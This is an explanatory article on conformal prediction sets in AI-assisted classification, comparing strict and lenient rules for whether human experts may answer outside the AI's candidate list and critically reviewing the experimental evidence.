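# Strict and lenient enforcement of AI prediction sets in expert decisions

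## Prediction sets and the two ways to enforce them

An AI system that helps people classify things usually offers one answer, which the person can accept or reject. Some newer systems instead offer a prediction set, a short list of candidate answers for one case, and leave the final choice to the person. Researchers have proposed prediction sets for medical diagnosis and other expert work, but have tested them mostly on everyday tasks such as naming the object in a photograph. These systems differ in whether the person must choose from the list or may give another answer.

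Suppose a person has to identify the animal in a noisy photograph, and the system has narrowed 16 possible labels to dog, cat and bear. She thinks she sees an elephant. Under strict enforcement she must choose one of the three labels, while under lenient enforcement she sees the same three but may still answer elephant. Strict enforcement forces her into an error if the animal is an elephant, but if it is a bear, it rules out her wrong answer and gives her another chance to get it right. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared the two designs on photographs of this kind and found higher accuracy under strict enforcement.

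### How conformal prediction builds the set

Most of this research relies on conformal prediction, which Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, trace to Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their group in the 1990s. The method starts with a trained classifier, which gives every label a probability. Because those probabilities are often unreliable, the method uses calibration examples, which are labelled examples not used to train the classifier, to measure how wrong the classifier tends to be. It then sets a cut-off based on that measurement.

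The recipe below follows *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), but the numbers are invented. Suppose there are nine calibration photographs (a real application would use hundreds). Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The score is close to 0 when the classifier was confidently right and close to 1 when it was badly wrong. In ascending order, the scores are 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.18, 0.27, 0.41, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.93.

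The designer then chooses alpha, the share of cases in which a set may miss the right answer. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer, so an alpha of 0.2 gives a target coverage of 80%. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration examples. Here n is 9, so the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.80.

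Now the noisy photograph arrives. The classifier gives dog 0.40, cat 0.26, bear 0.22 and elephant 0.08, and the other twelve labels share the remaining 0.04. Subtracting from 1 again, dog scores 0.60, cat 0.74, bear 0.78, elephant 0.92, and everything else 0.96 or more. The set keeps each label that scores 0.80 or less, which leaves dog, cat and bear. Other choices of alpha give other sets for the same photograph:

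| Alpha | Target coverage | Cut-off | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | none (a tenth score would be needed) | all 16 labels |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.93 | dog, cat, bear, elephant |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.80 | dog, cat, bear |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.65 | dog |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.41 | empty |

Lowering alpha raises the cut-off, which can add labels to a set but never remove them, so the sets are nested. Requiring 100% coverage makes the sets useless because it puts every label in every set.

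The guarantee rests on an argument about ranks. Suppose the calibration photographs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. Then the score of the new photograph's correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the ten scores. In eight of those places it lies at or below the eighth calibration score, so the set contains the right answer. The argument holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, the sets still reach the target coverage, but only as large random samples of the labels. If the new photographs are much noisier than the calibration ones, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

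Even when the coverage guarantee holds, it holds only on average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90%, which meets the target. A strict rule would then force the expert to give a wrong answer for everyone in group B, however much she knew, while a lenient rule would let her choose an answer outside the set.

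The 95% confidence level describes how often the sets contain the correct diagnosis over the long run of patients, and a particular patient may be of a type for whom the sets often miss. Bellotti and Zhao overlook this when they describe a patient whose set is disease B or disease D at 95% confidence and read it as a 95% probability that he has one of the two. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found the same mistake in applied papers that call conformal sets "personalized" or "individualized", and they compare it to the usual misreading of confidence intervals. They add that a set doesn't show how credible each member is, so someone who sees "dog, cat, bear" cannot tell that dog scored best.

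Coverage also depends on which calibration examples are drawn. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, coverage is typically between 88% and 92% with 1,000 examples and a 90% target. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez calibrated on 120 images. With that many, the same theory implies that coverage has a standard deviation of a little under 3 percentage points at the same target.

The basic procedure does not take into account who will use the set, and a set with higher coverage can make that person less accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels whose true probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The hypothetical expert never confuses the second label with the third, but often confuses either of them with the first. The best set to give her contains the second and third labels. She is then right 60% of the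 time, even though the set leaves out the most likely label. Conformal prediction with the usual scores cannot produce that set, because it adds labels in order of probability. The best it can do is offer all three labels, which lowers her accuracy to 49%.

### Strict, lenient and in between

The strict design comes from *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The system "forcefully asks" the expert for a label from the set, and the formal model assumes she never picks one outside it. The aim was to spare her from judging when to trust the system, which people often get wrong. With the expert restricted to the set, a higher alpha makes the sets smaller and the choice easier, but more sets omit the right answer. The designer can search for the alpha that makes experts most accurate, with only n cut-offs to compare for n calibration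 examples. Straitouri and colleagues argue that if experts may choose labels outside the set, the designer loses this control over accuracy, and the result also depends on how well each expert judges when to do so.

They compare the rule to the automation that stops a pilot from taking certain actions in normal flight, and add that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. Later work has kept the rule. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) applies it to a group of experts, each of whom must answer from the set before the system combines their answers.

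Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, proposed the lenient design at about the same time. Their participants saw a picture next to a prediction set and named the class themselves. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, kept all the labels on the screen and showed the set with its stated coverage. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, let people move freely through a very large collection of labels, reasoning that even a wrong set can be a clue. For example, a list of the wrong dog breeds still suggests that the picture shows a dog.

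These three lenient studies also differ from the strict work in that none of them searched for the alpha that suits people best, which makes the papers harder to compare. Babbar and colleagues fixed alpha at 0.1 in their first experiment and Zhang and colleagues fixed it at 0.05, while Cresswell and colleagues matched it to the error rate of a plain list of the classifier's top three labels. All three studies also used a more elaborate score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down.

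Several designs fall between a closed list and a fully open one, and they differ mainly in how much effort it takes to answer outside the list. A highlighted list with free entry takes the least, because the system marks its candidates but leaves every label available. An "Other" option adds a step. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez built their lenient version this way, with one button for each label in the set and an "Other" button for everything else. They also encouraged participants to stay inside the set, so even their lenient condition steered people toward it. A more demanding design accepts an outside answer only after the person gives a reason, as hospital ordering software often does. All of these count as lenient, since a determined person can always give the answer she wants.

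Babbar and colleagues also tried a system that learns which pictures to hand to the person without showing a prediction set. This system can be combined with strict or lenient enforcement.

A last variant is strict except when the set is empty, in which case the expert can choose from all the labels. Empty sets follow from the arithmetic, as the bottom row of the table shows, because sometimes no label scores well enough to be included. An empty set cannot contain the right answer, so allowing free choice does no harm, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez allowed it under both of their designs. An empty set counts as a miss when one measures coverage but does not force an error, so the share of forced errors under strict enforcement can be lower than the share of misses. As alpha rises and more sets are empty, the two designs become the same, with people working unaided.

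A single-label set, by contrast, leaves the person no decision under strict enforcement. She must choose that label even if she disagrees with it. When the label is correct, success is 100% by construction, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez left single-label sets out when they plotted success against set size for sets that contained the right answer.

Such sets can be very common. Zhang and colleagues built 25,000 sets at a 95% target for undistorted photographs, and about 56% of them held at most one label. Participants could choose labels outside the set, but a strict version of the same system would have settled most of those cases without human judgement. Nearly 5% of the sets had more than 100 labels, and a strict rule would hardly have narrowed participants' choices in those cases. A strict design therefore restricts people much more on some photographs than on others.

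### Staying in the set and leaving it

When experts may choose an answer outside the prediction set, the value of their answer depends on whether the set contains the right answer and whether they choose from the set (adherence) or outside it (an override).

| | Person stays in the set (adherence) | Person leaves the set (override) |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains the right answer | Right or wrong, depending on which label she picks | Mistaken override: always wrong |
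| Set misses the right answer | Always wrong | Successful override if she finds the right answer; otherwise still wrong |

Strict enforcement rules out the outcomes in the right-hand column, so it prevents every mistaken override and every successful one. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often each would have happened and on how well people choose when they must stay within the set. In the opening example, a person barred from answering elephant when the animal is a bear still has to pick bear over dog and cat. The remaining kind of override, a wrong answer given when the set doesn't contain the correct one, doesn't reduce accuracy, because any answer in the set would also have been wrong.

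Accuracy can vary widely at the same adherence rate. In 100 cases, the set might contain the right answer 90 times and the person might stay inside it 90 times, for an adherence rate of 90%. If her ten overrides fall exactly on the ten misses, all ten could succeed. If they all fall on sets that held the right answer, she makes ten mistaken overrides and also stays inside the ten sets that missed, for 20 certain errors. Cresswell and colleagues report the adherence rate as the "adoption rate". For their lenient condition, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez instead compare the number of successes when the set missed with the number of failures when it held the right answer. The first is the number of successful overrides. The second is larger than the number of mistaken overrides because it also includes cases where people stayed in the set and picked the wrong label.

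In this literature, "expert" means the person who decides, who is seldom a professional. The 2,751 participants of Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, as did those of Babbar, Zhang, Cresswell and their colleagues. Cresswell and colleagues chose tasks that need only fluent English. The experts in the first paper on strict sets were simulated, as were those of De Toni and colleagues. Money is part of the reason, since Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez spent £7,150 even without hiring any specialists.

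The substitution probably matters most for overrides. A participant who labels photographs online generally sees the same picture as the classifier and has little else to go on. A doctor may also know the patient's history or have examined the patient, and a successful override would draw on that sort of information. De Toni and colleagues remark that if the human has no such extra information, one may argue that combining human and machine is not a worthy goal.

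## Theory: when restricting the choice should raise accuracy

### The case for strict sets

Straitouri and colleagues proposed strict enforcement so that people would not have to judge when to trust the system. De Toni and colleagues call this the "key rationale" for restricting the expert.

The restriction also makes accuracy easier to predict. Leaving empty sets aside, a person under strict enforcement can be right only when the set contains the right answer (a covered case). Her accuracy is therefore coverage multiplied by her success rate on covered cases. Raising alpha lowers coverage but raises that success rate. Suppose she succeeds on 85% of covered cases at 95% coverage, on 92% at 90% coverage and on 97% at 80% coverage. Her overall accuracy is then 80.8%, 82.8% and 77.6%, so the middle setting is best. In simulations by Straitouri and colleagues, accuracy likewise rose with alpha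 up to an optimum and then fell. The best alpha was lower for more skilled simulated experts.

To find the optimum, the designer has to estimate how well people will choose from sets they have never seen. Straitouri and colleagues estimated this from records of how people confuse labels when they work alone. Suppose people shown a noisy image of a bear answer bear 50% of the time, dog 25%, cat 15% and elephant 10%. If the set is dog, cat and bear, the model removes elephant and rescales the rest, so the predicted share choosing bear is 50/90, or about 56%. The rescaling assumes that removing elephant doesn't change how people choose among the other three. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and many experiments have found settings where it fails.

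In simulations with ten labels, an expert and a classifier that were each right 50% of the time reached 68% accuracy together. An expert who was right 90% of the time stayed at 90% when paired with a classifier that was right 30% of the time. On CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with about 50 human answers each, people alone were right 94.7% of the time and the best classifier 96.4%, while the simulated combination reached 99.0%. The simulations compared strict enforcement only with unaided work. Simulating a lenient system would have required a model of when people choose a label outside the set, and Straitouri and colleagues say that discrete choice theory offers little guidance on that.

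Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez later dropped the model of the expert and searched for the best alpha using real answers. Strict enforcement helps with this too. When an expert correctly answers bear from the set dog, cat and bear, the researchers assume she would also have been right with any smaller set that contained bear. They know she would have been wrong with any non-empty set that left bear out. One answer therefore gives information about many values of alpha, and a single pass over their 120 cut-offs takes roughly seven answers instead of 120. Under lenient enforcement, the inference about sets without bear fails because she might have answered bear anyway.

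The assumption about smaller sets, called counterfactual monotonicity, concerns what the same person would have done in the same case with a different set, so no experiment can check it directly. An experiment can check the weaker assumption that people do better on average with smaller sets, as long as the sets contain the right answer. This weaker assumption held except on the easiest images, where almost everyone was right anyway.

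### The accuracy ceiling and the value of free choice

Under strict enforcement, accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. If coverage is 95%, an expert who is right 97% of the time on her own must lose at least two percentage points. If two of the five missed cases in every hundred have empty sets, and people may choose freely in those cases, the maximum rises to 97%. This limit matters most for people who are already very accurate. In the CIFAR-10H simulation, an accuracy of 99.0% was possible only because the sets missed the right answer on at most about 1% of the images.

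The general argument against strictness is that extra options cannot hurt someone who uses them well. Under lenient enforcement, a person can still choose from the set every time, so her best strategy is at least as good as under strict enforcement. It is better if she can sometimes recognise that the set has missed the right answer and find that answer herself. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) relies on a parallel result from economics, that someone who updates her beliefs correctly never expects to do worse with a more informative signal. An ideal decision-maker should therefore see the set and keep all her options. Strict enforcement can raise accuracy only because real people fall short of this ideal, for instance by choosing outside sets that they should have trusted.

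Xu studies a different reason for restricting people, which is that even someone who reasons perfectly may want something different from the person in charge. One example is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. Reports with high scores are automatically screened in for investigation, and a social worker decides the rest. Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the probability of maltreatment is above 30%, but a worker who finds investigations burdensome starts one only above 50%. If his private information would move the probability to either 20% or 60%, the agency gains by letting him decide, because it would agree with him in both cases. If it would move the probability to either 20% or 40%, he never investigates, so his information doesn't help the agency.

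Xu's model has only two actions, so restricting the worker means taking the decision away from him. The idea of giving an agent a limited menu goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the 1970s. The papers on strict prediction sets measure only accuracy, so they justify restriction by people's mistakes and don't consider conflicting aims.

Even an ideal decision-maker who knows only the prediction set and its coverage sometimes has reason to consider answers outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) derives the rule that minimises her worst-case expected loss. For each action, she takes the largest loss over the answers in the set. If some answer outside the set would give a larger loss, she adds alpha times the difference, where 1 − alpha is the set's coverage. She then chooses the action with the smallest total.

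A set might list two harmless skin conditions, with alpha at 0.05. Sending the patient home carries a loss of at most 1 if the set is right, but 100 if he has melanoma, so the formula gives 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95. A biopsy with a loss of 4 whatever he has is better, but a rule requiring the doctor to act on one of the two listed conditions would forbid it. When all wrong answers carry the same loss, though, leaving the set is never better under the formula. Wang and Dobriban derive the formula by assuming that coverage holds for each kind of case separately, which ordinary conformal prediction doesn't guarantee.

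### The break-even condition

Whether strict enforcement gains more than it loses depends on five quantities:

- c is coverage.
- m is the override rate on covered cases, so it measures mistaken overrides.
- q is the share of those overriders who would have been right if they had had to choose from the set.
- w is the override rate on missed cases.
- s is the share of the overrides on missed cases that are right.

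Assume for now that people who stay in the set choose the same label under both designs, and that no set is empty. On covered cases, the two designs then differ only for the people who leave. They are always wrong under lenient enforcement, and a share q of them would be right under strict enforcement, which therefore gains c·m·q. On missed cases everyone is wrong under strict enforcement, while under lenient enforcement a share w leaves and a share s of those finds the right answer. Strict enforcement loses (1 − c)·w·s. It gives higher accuracy when

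c·m·q > (1 − c)·w·s.

With invented values of c = 0.95, m = 0.04, q = 0.6, w = 0.3 and s = 0.7, the left side is 0.0228 and the right side is 0.0105. In 10,000 cases, strict enforcement would correct 228 wrong answers and make 105 right answers wrong, so it would be more accurate than lenient enforcement by 1.2 percentage points. If people were much better at noticing misses, with w = 0.9 and s = 0.8, the right side would rise to 0.036 and lenient enforcement would be more accurate by 1.3 points.

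High coverage favors strict enforcement because it creates many more opportunities for mistaken overrides than for successful ones. If q and s are equal, lenient enforcement is more accurate only if w is more than c/(1 − c) times m. At 95% coverage, people would have to leave the set more than 19 times as often on missed cases as on covered ones. At 80% coverage, they would have to do so more than 4 times as often. With equal q and s and 95% coverage, once people leave more than about 5.3% of the covered sets, lenient enforcement cannot be more accurate, even if they leave every set that missed.

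The table uses the behaviour values from the first example (m = 0.04, q = 0.6, w = 0.3, s = 0.7) and changes only coverage.

| Coverage | Wrong answers that strict enforcement corrects, per 10,000 cases | Right answers that it rules out, per 10,000 cases | Ratio of w to m above which lenient enforcement wins, if q = s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 238 | 21 | 99 |
| 95% | 228 | 105 | 19 |
| 90% | 216 | 210 | 9 |
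| 80% | 192 | 420 | 4 |

The two designs break even at just under 90% coverage. In practice, people's behaviour would probably change with coverage. Lower coverage means smaller sets, which exclude more people's first choices and so may raise m. But smaller sets also make it easier to pick the right label, which may raise q.

Of the five quantities, q is the hardest to measure, because a lenient system never records what people who chose an answer outside the set would have chosen from within it. The model based on people's confusions implies a value for q. Its rescaling assumes that people who would have said elephant choose from the set like everyone else, so 56% of them would choose bear. That figure may be too high, because someone who leaves a set containing the right answer has already seen that answer and found it unconvincing.

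Straitouri and colleagues also tried a much harsher version, in which every simulated expert whose preferred label is left out of the set picks a wrong label from it. This amounts to q = 0 for every set with more than one label. The experts still became more accurate on CIFAR-10H, because accurate classifiers produce many sets that contain only the right label, and for those sets q is 1.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people who stay in the set choose alike under both designs. People who know they cannot leave might compare the remaining labels more carefully, or they might stop trying. At 95% coverage and with m = 0.04, a change of one percentage point in the success rate of those who stay in covered sets changes overall accuracy by 0.9 points, which is most of the 1.2-point advantage in the first example.

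De Toni and colleagues explain the result of the direct experiment with a simpler comparison. Under lenient enforcement, there were fewer successes on missed cases than failures on covered cases. But those failures include wrong choices from within the set, which strict enforcement does not prevent. In the example with w = 0.9 and s = 0.8, lenient enforcement is more accurate. If 20% of those who stay in a covered set choose wrongly, failures on covered cases make up 22% of all cases and successes on missed cases only 3.6%, so the simpler comparison would wrongly favor strict enforcement.

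The condition also counts every error equally. Hullman and colleagues object to accuracy as a general measure of decision quality partly for this reason, since a doctor may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely. If some errors are more serious than others, one can weight each side of the condition by the value of a right answer in the cases it covers. In the first example, lenient enforcement becomes the better design once a successful override is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as correcting an error through strict enforcement. This could easily happen if the sets tend to miss rare and dangerous diseases.

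### When coverage is lower than promised

The c in the condition is the coverage actually achieved, which can be well below the target if new cases differ from the calibration data. A designer who aims for 95% and assumes the behaviour in the first example would choose strict enforcement. If coverage then fell to 80% and the behaviour stayed the same, strict enforcement would lower accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, as the table shows.

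A change in the data favours lenient enforcement more when it harms the classifier but not the people. A new scanner might confuse the classifier while radiologists read its images as well as before. Coverage then falls while w and s stay high, so the freedom to leave the set becomes valuable. If the new images are blurrier, people get worse too, so s probably falls, and they may leave covered sets more often. Lenient enforcement then protects accuracy less than the drop in coverage suggests, but a rising override rate can still alert the designer that something has changed. A strict system provides no such signal unless it lets people record that they disagree.

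Coverage can also be poor for some kinds of case even when the overall figure is on target. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, study collections in which a few labels are very common and most are rare, such as a set of plant photographs covering 1,081 species. Standard conformal prediction often has poor coverage for some of these species, and most of the threatened species, which botanists particularly want to find, are among the rare ones. If coverage were 97% for common plants and 60% for rare ones, and experts behaved as in the first example, strict enforcement would be better for the common plants and lenient enforcement for the rare ones. The designer cannot simply apply a different rule to each group, because nobody knows in advance whether a plant belongs to a rare species.

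One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each species, which guarantees coverage for all of them but produces very large sets when there are few examples per species. Ding and colleagues instead propose dividing each label's probability by how common the label is, so that rare labels enter the set more easily. The overall guarantee still holds, and they aim to raise average coverage across species without making the sets too large to use. A strict system with these sets would exclude the correct species for fewer rare plants, though some species could still have poor coverage.

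### Comparison with the unaided person

Straitouri and colleagues want a system from which the expert "can only benefit", meaning that her accuracy with it is never lower than her accuracy alone. Strict enforcement doesn't ensure this by itself, because the expert who is 97% accurate alone can be at most 95% accurate when the sets have 95% coverage. It also requires a good choice of alpha. If alpha is low enough, every set contains every label and the expert chooses as she would alone, so the best alpha cannot be worse than no system. However, they search only over cut-offs taken from the calibration scores, and even the highest of these can exclude a label. A designer who wants this fallback has to add the full set of labels as a candidate.

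Sometimes experts are most accurate when they can choose from the full list. In the three-label example from De Toni and colleagues, the expert is right 49% of the time with all three labels. Conformal prediction could instead offer her the top two labels, which would lower her accuracy to 41%, or only the top label, which would lower it to 40%. In such cases, the best alpha makes the system always show every label, and Straitouri and colleagues describe such a system as harmless but useless.

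The designer also has to identify the best alpha from limited data. With 1,200 images and 1,200 cut-offs, the paper's formula allows an error of about 6.5 percentage points in each estimate at 95% confidence, so the chosen alpha could be as much as 13 points worse than the best one. Straitouri and colleagues call the formula fairly conservative, and in their simulations the chosen alpha performed very close to the best. They claim the guarantee only as the amount of data approaches infinity. The formula also covers only the error from sampling images. A wrong model of how people choose would add error that more images would not remove.

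A lenient system can also show the full list, leaving people to work unaided, so its best alpha is no worse than having no system. The advantage of strict enforcement is that the designer knows in advance what happens when the set omits the correct answer, and can estimate the rest from people's unaided answers. With a lenient system, someone has to observe how people use the sets, including when they choose an answer outside them.

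### People whom the system makes wrong

A strict system can raise average accuracy and still make some people wrong who would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, the harm occurs exactly when the set excludes the right answer and the person would have chosen it alone. A designer can therefore estimate the harm before anyone uses the system by counting how many correct unaided answers the sets would have excluded. If people alone give 770 right answers in 1,000 cases and the sets would have excluded 20 of those, the harm is 2% of all cases. Under the weaker assumption about averages, the data give only lower and upper limits on the harm, and these are often far apart.

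In tests on the noisy photographs, every setting caused some harm except the one that kept the full list. The most accurate settings did not keep harm below 1%, so a designer who insisted on that limit would have to accept more errors overall. A hospital might accept this, since doctors take "first, do no harm" seriously, but the limit applies to average harm, so one group of patients could still suffer most of it.

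Lenient enforcement doesn't eliminate this harm, because people may give up a right answer when the set leaves it out. Suppose 60% of people would have been right alone on the missed cases. At 95% coverage, strict enforcement then harms 3% of all cases. With the behaviour in the first example, only 21% of answers on missed cases are right under lenient enforcement. Even if everyone who gave those right answers would also have been right alone, lenient enforcement harms almost 2% of all cases.

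Another approach is to ask the person first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) has the person and the AI system build the set together, to keep right answers the person already had and add right answers she missed. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes the basic version, in which the person proposes a set of plausible answers and the AI system revises it, with a limit on how often it may drop a right answer she proposed. A strict rule applied to the revised set would seldom force her to abandon a right answer she had named. However, she would have to write down her candidates in every case before seeing any help, and a right answer that occurred to her only later would not have this protection.

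## A direct experimental comparison of strict and lenient sets

Strict enforcement helps only if people often choose answers outside sets they should have trusted, and we can learn how often they do only by observing them. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez ran an experiment in which people classified the same photographs, with the same prediction sets, under both strict and lenient enforcement. They released a first version of the paper in 2023 and published the final version in 2024 at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

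### The photographs and the questionnaires

The photographs come from ImageNet16H, a collection that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2022. It contains 1,200 photographs, each with one of 16 labels, such as bear, truck or keyboard, and four copies of each photograph with different amounts of noise. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used only the copies with the second-highest amount, because people sometimes but not always recognise what those copies show. People choosing from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier, an image-recognition network called VGG-19, was right 84.8%.

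The researchers drew 120 photographs at random for calibration and kept the other 1,080 for evaluation. The 120 calibration scores give 120 possible cut-offs, and so 120 values of alpha to compare, from 0.008 to 0.992. For each photograph, they worked out every set that these cut-offs could produce and collected answers on all of them. This gave 19,200 pairs of a photograph and a set, or 16 per photograph, the same number one gets by starting with the classifier's top label and adding the others one at a time until the set holds all 16.

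They spread the pairs of photographs and sets over 715 multiple-choice questionnaires. In the strict version, the options were the labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let participants choose a label outside the set. The 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers, or about 71 per person and ten per pair.

Because there are answers for every set, accuracy at any alpha can be calculated afterwards. Each photograph has a set that this alpha would produce, and a share of the answers people gave with that set were right. Averaging these shares over the photographs gives one point on an accuracy curve. If the noisy bear gets the set dog, cat and bear at alphas of 0.19, 0.2 and 0.21, the same answers count towards all three points. Neighbouring points share most of their data, so a gap that persists along the curve is much weaker evidence than 120 separate experiments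 would be.

This method assumes that alpha affects an answer only through the set on the screen. The assumption is more doubtful for the lenient version, where a person's decision to answer outside the set depends partly on how much they trust the system. Someone who worked for months with small sets that sometimes omitted the correct answer might learn when to answer outside them, or might stop trusting them.

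Participants probably saw a mix of set sizes, since nothing in the description suggests that a questionnaire used only one alpha. Every non-empty set contains the classifier's top label, so if the questionnaires used all the pairs equally, the set contained the right answer in at least about 85% of the questions. The true share was higher because larger sets contain the right answer more often. The lenient curve therefore shows how people treat a given set when they are new to the system, and long experience with one alpha could change that.

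### How the two versions differed

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez do not state how they divided participants between the two versions, or how many answers each version received. The versions had consent forms with different instructions and different example questions, which suggests that each person saw only one version. If participants were not assigned at random, the two groups may have differed in ways that affected accuracy. For example, if the researchers ran the lenient version later, they might have recruited less careful people for it, and the resulting difference in accuracy would look like an effect of the rule.

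The lenient version also steered people towards the set by encouraging them to stay in it and adding an extra step if they chose "Other". The paper contains no estimate of how much either discouraged people from leaving the set.

Both features should reduce overrides and so make the lenient version behave more like the strict one. Their effect on the accuracy gap is less clear. People who only slightly doubt the set are the most likely to stay with it when leaving takes effort, and their overrides may be the least accurate. In that case, the lenient version would have done even worse against strict enforcement if leaving had been easier. But the encouragement may also have kept some people from giving a correct answer they knew when the set didn't include it, in which case the lenient version would have done better without it.

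### Accuracy under the two designs

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that participants were more accurate under strict enforcement across the full spectrum of "competitive" alpha values, but they don't say which values count as competitive. Their main chart covers alpha up to 0.5. A second chart covers the whole range, including high values at which participants are equally accurate under the two designs.

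Comparing the two designs at the same alpha could be unfair if each works best at a different alpha, because a designer would want to compare the best strict system with the best lenient one. But if the strict curve is higher at every competitive alpha, its highest point is also above the lenient curve's highest point, so the strict design still performs better after both are tuned. The lenient curve includes the alpha that Babbar and colleagues used in their earlier lenient study, so the lenient design's lower performance is not due to a single poorly chosen alpha.

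The size of the advantage, and therefore its practical importance, is less clear, since the researchers state neither the best accuracy of each version nor the gap between them. The marks on the accuracy axis go up to 0.875 in steps of 0.025, so no point on either curve reached 90%. The best strict system therefore improved on unaided people by less than 14 percentage points, and its lead over the best lenient system was also under 14 points.

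The classifier scored 84.8% without any human help, and the text gives no figure that would show whether the best strict system was more accurate. If it was not, an organisation that cares only about accuracy would do better to use the classifier's top label and leave people out. This question is separate from whether strict enforcement is better than lenient.

The charts include 95% confidence intervals. If the answers were split evenly between the versions, each pair of photograph and set received about five answers per version, or about 5,400 answers for each point on the charts. With accuracy around 85% and independent answers, the margin would be roughly one percentage point either way. But each participant gave about 71 answers, and some people are more careful than others, so the answers are not fully independent and an interval that assumed they were would be too narrow.

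The researchers stated their conclusion more firmly in the 2024 abstract than in an earlier one. In the earlier abstract, they wrote that systems that limit people's agency "may offer greater performance" than those that do not. In the 2024 abstract, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez write that limiting agency "leads to greater performance", but they restrict the claim to systems based on prediction sets. Both abstracts report the same 2,751 participants. The body of the final paper is more cautious, and there the result only "suggests" the general conclusion.

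### Why the curves meet at high alpha

At the highest alpha in the experiment, 0.992, the cut-off is the lowest of the 120 calibration scores. The set for a new photograph contains the right answer only about once in 121 cases, and most sets are empty. Both rules let people choose freely when the set was empty, so nearly everyone is working unaided. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report that both curves approach the accuracy of people working alone.

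The designs should also give similar results at very low alpha, where the sets contain nearly every label, because a strict rule then forbids almost no answers and "Other" adds almost none. Any difference between the designs has to come from intermediate values of alpha, where sets are small enough to exclude plausible answers but are not usually empty.

If the lenient curve at high alpha used only the lenient group's answers, and the strict curve only the strict group's, equal accuracy where the curves meet would suggest that the groups were about equally skilled. If both curves used the same unaided answers, they would meet regardless of the groups' skill. The researchers don't specify which they did.

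The 76.0% accuracy for people alone apparently comes from questions in the main study that happened to offer all 16 labels, not from a separate group who never saw a narrowed set. When Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shuffled some of the answers in a later test, the accuracy of people "on their own" changed because the shuffling included answers given with the full set of labels. The people who gave those answers had probably just answered other questions with short lists. That probably didn't change their accuracy much on photographs of common objects, but a separate group would have given a cleaner baseline.

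### Mistaken and successful overrides

To explain the gap, the researchers counted two kinds of answer in the lenient version. The first is a right answer that the set had missed, which is a successful override. They describe the second as a failure when the set contained the right answer. De Toni and colleagues read this description literally, which would include wrong choices from within the set.

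However, the formula printed on the chart is narrower than the caption and counts an answer only if it lies outside a set that contained the right one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez describe the count the same way in the notes to their published code. The chart therefore compares successful overrides with mistaken ones and excludes wrong choices from within the set. Successful overrides were consistently fewer.

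The chart's counts of successful overrides evidently exclude free choices made after an empty set. Near an alpha of 1, almost all of the 1,080 evaluation photographs have empty sets, and people choosing freely are right on about three-quarters of them. Even one answer per photograph would give around 800 right answers, but the last mark on the chart's axis is 300. The counts therefore cover only people who saw at least one label and rejected all the labels they saw. Calculating override rates from these counts would require the number of answers behind each point.

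If strict enforcement is better, one would expect more mistaken overrides than successful ones, but that pattern doesn't prove strict enforcement is better. The answer also depends on q from the break-even condition, the share of mistaken overriders who would have chosen the right label if restricted to the set.

The following table shows an invented case with 60 mistaken and 30 successful overrides, assuming that people who stay in the set choose the same label under both designs.

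| Share of mistaken overriders who would have been right inside the set (q) | Wrong answers corrected by strict enforcement | Right answers prevented | Net effect of strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 30 | 12 fewer right answers |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | no change |
| 0.7 | 42 | 30 | 12 more right answers |

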